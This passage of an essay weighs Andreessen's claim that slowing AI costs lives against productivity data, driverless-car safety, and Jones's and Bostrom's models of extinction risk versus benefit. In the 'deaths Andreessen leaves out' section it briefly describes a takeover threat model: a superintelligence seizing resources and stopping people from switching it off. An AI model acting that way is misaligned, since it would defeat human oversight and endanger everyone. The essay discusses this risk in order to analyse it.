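The newest figures are fairly good. Productivity outside farming rose by 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the last of those quarters it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, though the rate in manufacturing was only 0.3 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The 2.1 and 3.6 percent figures imply that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent in the previous three quarters, which is Gordon's post-1970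 average. Quarterly figures jump around and statisticians revise them, so one strong quarter isn't enough to show that the slowdown is over.

These figures also don't separate technology from capital, and AI has brought a great deal of new capital. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025, though it was only 4 percent of the economy. The category includes ordinary office computers, but data centres drove the boom. Furman cautioned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown faster, perhaps enough to replace half of what AI investment contributed. America also imports much of the equipment, and imports do not count towards its output, so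 the net contribution was smaller still.

Building a data centre adds to that year's output even if no one later does anything useful with it, but it contributes to technology only if firms go on to produce more from the same labour and capital. The boom therefore does not yet confirm Andreessen's view of AI. However, the delay example leaves out the short-term harm of an abrupt halt to AI development, which could stop much of this construction and cut growth at once, possibly enough to cause a recession. That harm would be serious, as it is when any investment boom ends, but it would not amount to lasting stagnation.

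### Andreessen at the Federal Reserve

By late 2026 Andreessen himself was predicting, as an adviser to the US Federal Reserve, that AI might do little for growth. In July the Fed had named him, Jones and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive who runs Xbox, to lead a task force that will assess the economic impact of AI and other general-purpose technologies (Federal Reserve, *Productivity and Jobs*, 2026).

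In an August letter published by Senator Warnock's office (2026), six senators objected that all three leaders have direct financial ties to the AI industry. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, had said he wanted experts who might disagree with one another, and had pointed out that one of the three was an academic. The senators noted that this academic, Jones, was on leave at Anthropic. They asked Warsh to add people who had no such ties and could speak for workers.

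On 16 November Andreessen previewed his contribution to the task force's report at a conference at the San Francisco Fed. He said that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by the size of AI's effect on the economy. According to *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026), he argued, as in his interview with Pethokoukis, that health care, education and housing, unlike technology and media, "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". Those three sectors account for some of Americans' biggest expenses. In his view, AI may therefore destroy fewer jobs than people fear, but it may also do little for growth, and "we may just continue to stagnate".

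Other speakers were more hopeful. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive. Erik Wexler, who heads the Providence hospital group, said AI tools that transcribe appointments save some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. So health care can use AI, but the effect on productivity depends on whether those doctors see more patients or go home earlier. Both claims come from executives describing their own organizations.

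Warsh wants recommendations from all five of the Fed's new task forces by the end of the year but has warned that some may be late. This one had not reported by 21 November, when it was still examining who will gain from AI and how widely jobs will change, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026).

Andreessen's remarks weaken the case for a link between the speed of AI and the rate of growth. If large parts of the economy cannot absorb AI, better models add little growth there, so delaying them has little effect on those sectors. Suppose the resistant sectors make up a third of the economy and AI adds 1.5 points to growth everywhere else. Growth across the whole economy rises by 1 point at first. But as prices fall in the sectors that use AI, people spend a growing share of their income on the resistant ones, and the boost shrinks. Economists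 call this Baumol's cost disease, and it extends the bottleneck argument from a laboratory to the whole economy.

Andreessen probably means the remarks as an extension of his old complaint. His word "deceleration" covers the use of technology as well as its development, so a rule that keeps AI out of hospitals counts as deceleration, just as a pause in a laboratory does. In June he had argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional rather than technological, according to the summary of his conversation with Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS (Andreessen and Girishankar 2026, in *Beyond P(doom)*). This reading of his San Francisco remarks is consistent with the manifesto and is the more natural one.

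It leads to a different policy, however. If medical licensing and building rules are the main obstacle, the remedy is to change them, which a government could do while slowing development of the most powerful models. The stagnation Andreessen described in November would happen with AI advancing at full speed, so by his own account fast AI is not enough to prevent it. He could still argue that slower AI would make things worse. To show how much worse, he would need an estimate of how much AI can add to growth under the rules that hospitals, schools and builders face.

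## Would slower AI cost lives?

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls those deaths "a form of murder". He is claiming that slowing AI causes deaths and that every possible slowdown would do so, and he is accusing people of a crime.

The claim that slowing AI would lead to deaths is reasonable. If AI would have found a cure in 2030 but a slowdown delays it until 2032, some people it could have saved will die in between. Many who want more caution accept this. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered the manifesto in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism". He wants far more care with AI than Andreessen does, but he calls the losses from even a decade of delay "incredibly high" (quoted in Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*).

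The word "any" is harder to defend. Delaying a video generator by a month kills nobody, and some delays save lives. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies, many of whom died, but very few of the babies affected were American.

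It is also unclear whom Andreessen is arguing with. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and 404 Media said he was "fighting a strawman". Buterin suggested that a ban on the most advanced AI research might exempt biomedical AI. An exemption would reduce the harm from a slowdown but not remove it, since medical researchers also use general-purpose models.

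### Is it murder?

Murder ordinarily means killing someone on purpose. A regulator who holds up an AI system does not intend anyone's death and usually can't know who would have lived. Most legal systems do not treat failing to save someone as homicide unless the person who failed to act had a duty to help, such as a parent's duty to a child or a doctor's to a patient.

Andreessen could reply that banning something is an act, not an omission. Someone who holds back a lifeguard does something worse than someone who fails to swim out and help. But we blame him because the rescue would probably have worked and he had no good reason to stop it. If he reasonably feared that the lifeguard's boat would run over other swimmers, we wouldn't call him a murderer.

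Andreessen uses the word "murder" only for deaths caused by delaying AI. There is a real bias behind his accusation. Buterin complains that medical ethicists tend to treat 20 deaths in a botched experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. Correcting this bias means counting both kinds of death equally, so deaths from a reckless release count as well. The company that released the system also played a more direct part in those deaths than a cautious regulator plays in deaths from disease.

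### Driverless cars

Car crashes are Andreessen's best example, because driverless cars are already on the road. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has published figures up to September 2025 that cover 127 million miles with no human driver. Compared with people driving the same distance in the same cities, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured someone and about 80 percent fewer that injured anyone. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because at the American rate of about one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have had only one or two over that distance.

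About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars eventually replaced all human drivers and cut deaths by 80 percent, they would save about 31,000 lives a year. Starting the changeover a year late would delay every stage by a year, so it would lead to about 31,000 more deaths in total, however long the changeover took.

That is a strong argument against needlessly delaying driverless cars. But most proposals to slow AI are about pausing the largest general-purpose models. The argument applies much less to them, because a government could pause those models and still license driverless taxis.

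Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, drew a different lesson from driverless cars in his reply to the manifesto. He argued that people have to trust a risky technology before they will adopt it, so companies that break the public's trust slow adoption themselves. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, soon became a good example. Two weeks before the manifesto appeared, one of its taxis in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

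Waymo kept its permits and went on expanding, so Cruise's failure did not stop the technology. Andreessen blames delay on the people who restrain technology, but Cruise was to blame for much of its own delay.

### The deaths Andreessen leaves out

Andreessen considers the people who die while AI is delayed, but AI safety researchers also consider the people AI might kill, possibly everyone. Existential risk is their term for the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The manifesto uses the term only as the first in a list of names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, alongside "sustainability" and "trust and safety". Andreessen thus dismisses the people who worry about the risk without answering them.

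In June 2023, Andreessen had argued in "Why AI Will Save the World" that AI is a machine with no wishes of its own, and that expecting it to decide to kill humanity is a category error. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to that essay, not the manifesto, in "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI". Patel complained that Andreessen had mostly dismissed the danger instead of engaging with the arguments for it.

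Those arguments do not depend on AI being alive or hating anyone. Buterin gives the usual one, which is that a system can pursue any goal better with more resources and nobody able to interfere. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might therefore take resources that people need and stop them from switching it off. Engineers do not know how to give such a system goals that stay reliable in unfamiliar situations. Buterin admits the argument is speculative, but he thinks it has survived enough scrutiny to take seriously.

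Nielsen is not fully convinced that more capable machines would end up in charge. He points out that people still run chess, even though computers play it far better than they do. But a chess program can only move pieces on a board, while companies are giving AI agents access to computers, money and laboratories.

Buterin also questions whether speed is the right thing to argue about. He wants to accelerate technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, and to be more selective about the rest. He calls this "d/acc", with the d standing for defence, decentralisation or differential. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* describes it as more nuanced than Andreessen's position and as an alternative to giving governments control of AI. Faster vaccines would save lives whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. But Buterin acknowledges that better defences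 do not settle what to do about superintelligence, so someone still has to decide how long to wait for it.

### How much safety would a delay have to buy?

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths. A one-year delay would then cost 6 million lives. With 8.3 billion people alive, cutting the chance that everyone dies by about 0.07 percentage points, or 1 in 1,400, would save the same number on average. In general:

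break-even cut in risk = lives AI would save each year × years of delay ÷ people alive

Whether 0.07 percentage points is a lot depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent can justify a year's delay if they believe the extra work would remove a little under a hundredth of that risk. At 1 percent, the year would have to remove about a fourteenth. Someone who puts it at 0.05 percent can't justify the delay this way, because even removing the whole risk would save too few lives.

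The answer also depends on how many deaths AI can prevent. The break-even cut would rise to about 0.36 points if AI could prevent half of them, mainly by treating the diseases of old age, and fall to 0.007 points if it could prevent one in a hundred. Counting future generations lowers the break-even cut, because people alive now would die during a delay, but extinction would also rule out everyone who might be born later. Including one more generation of 8.3 billion people halves the figure.

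All of this assumes that a delay makes AI safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a delay could still raise total risk, since a well-behaved superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Delay therefore tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and to increase it if the risk from AI is small.

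Rivals are a more immediate problem. Andreessen warns in the manifesto that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". If a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the world may get a more dangerous AI only slightly later than it would have got a safer one. A pause is much easier to defend if all the leading developers join it and can check on one another, or if the one that pauses is far enough ahead to use some of its lead to work on safety.

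### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, whose work on population and ideas complicates Andreessen's list of three sources, has also modelled this trade-off. In his first model, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use. He says openly that he made these numbers up to illustrate the trade-off. Society should keep using AI as long as

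yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth from AI

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A yearly risk of 1 percent is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, less than the 10 percent gain, so society goes ahead. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the loss would be 12 percent and society should stop at once.

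As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra income, so eventually society should stop running the AI. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer with a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

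In his second model, society takes the whole risk once, at the start. Without AI, income per person grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| What each doubling of income adds | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited income at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
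| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because the good that money can do has an upper limit. Longer lives matter far more. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Jones notes that this gain is "in the same units" as the loss from extinction.

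Jones's model gives Andreessen a better argument than his economic one. If Jones is right, the case for taking risks with AI depends mostly on medicine, and Andreessen is right to emphasise the lives AI could save. But in Jones's model, an AI that makes people rich without helping them live much longer is also worth very little risk.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, so his cut-offs are not an argument against delay. He says delay may be best while the risk can still fall, and that his calculations apply once it can fall no further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. Houlden's original results contained a coding error. In the corrected version of August 2025, a pause is best in some cases.

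### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for putting safety far ahead of speed and, more recently, for accepting large risks to get superintelligence soon. His conclusions differ mainly because the two arguments count different people's lives.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counts everyone who could ever live. He estimates that if humanity could settle the nearby galaxies, each second of delay would lose at least ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay would need to reduce the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. Few people would accept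 this result in full, since it gives people who may never exist the same weight as the living.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today. He notes that 170,000 of them die every day, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, the average person would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

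Those limits, like Jones's, come from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom considers a delayed launch, his advice becomes more cautious. If safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, he finds that the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20 percent and over nine years for a starting risk of 50 percent.

The eight-month figure depends on a questionable simplification. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom gives everyone a 1 in 40 (2.5 percent) chance of dying each year. Only about 0.75 percent of people actually die each year, because most deaths come late in life. His model therefore makes a short wait look more than three times as deadly as it is. With a death rate close to the real one, the same formula gives a best delay of roughly ten years instead of eight months. At a starting risk of 5 percent, the best choice under the formula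 is still to launch at once.

In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom often finds it best to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the system to study. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. At the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he has left out important factors, including the effect on future generations.

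The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's leaning towards speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom argues that older people have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less time to wait. Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### The slowdowns proposed in 2026

The delays now being proposed are much shorter than those in these models. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment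 (making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic and work at its rivals continue during the delay.

If useful capabilities slip by the same two to three days, and AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, the delay would lead to about 40,000 deaths. It would offset those deaths if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.0005 percentage points, or 1 in 200,000. Six weeks of extra safety work could plausibly achieve that if the risk is anywhere near 1 percent. A 90-day wait that delayed the whole field would lead to about 1.5 million deaths and would need to lower the risk by nearly 0.02 points. If developers had to wait again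 after each new model, the deaths would add up.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). Andreessen's manifesto lists regulatory capture as an enemy, and his June 2023 essay accused some AI executives of seeking rules to protect them from competition. The suspicion is fair, because large companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than start-ups can. That is a reason to write the rules carefully and exempt small developers, but it doesn't affect whether a short delay would cause more deaths than it prevents.
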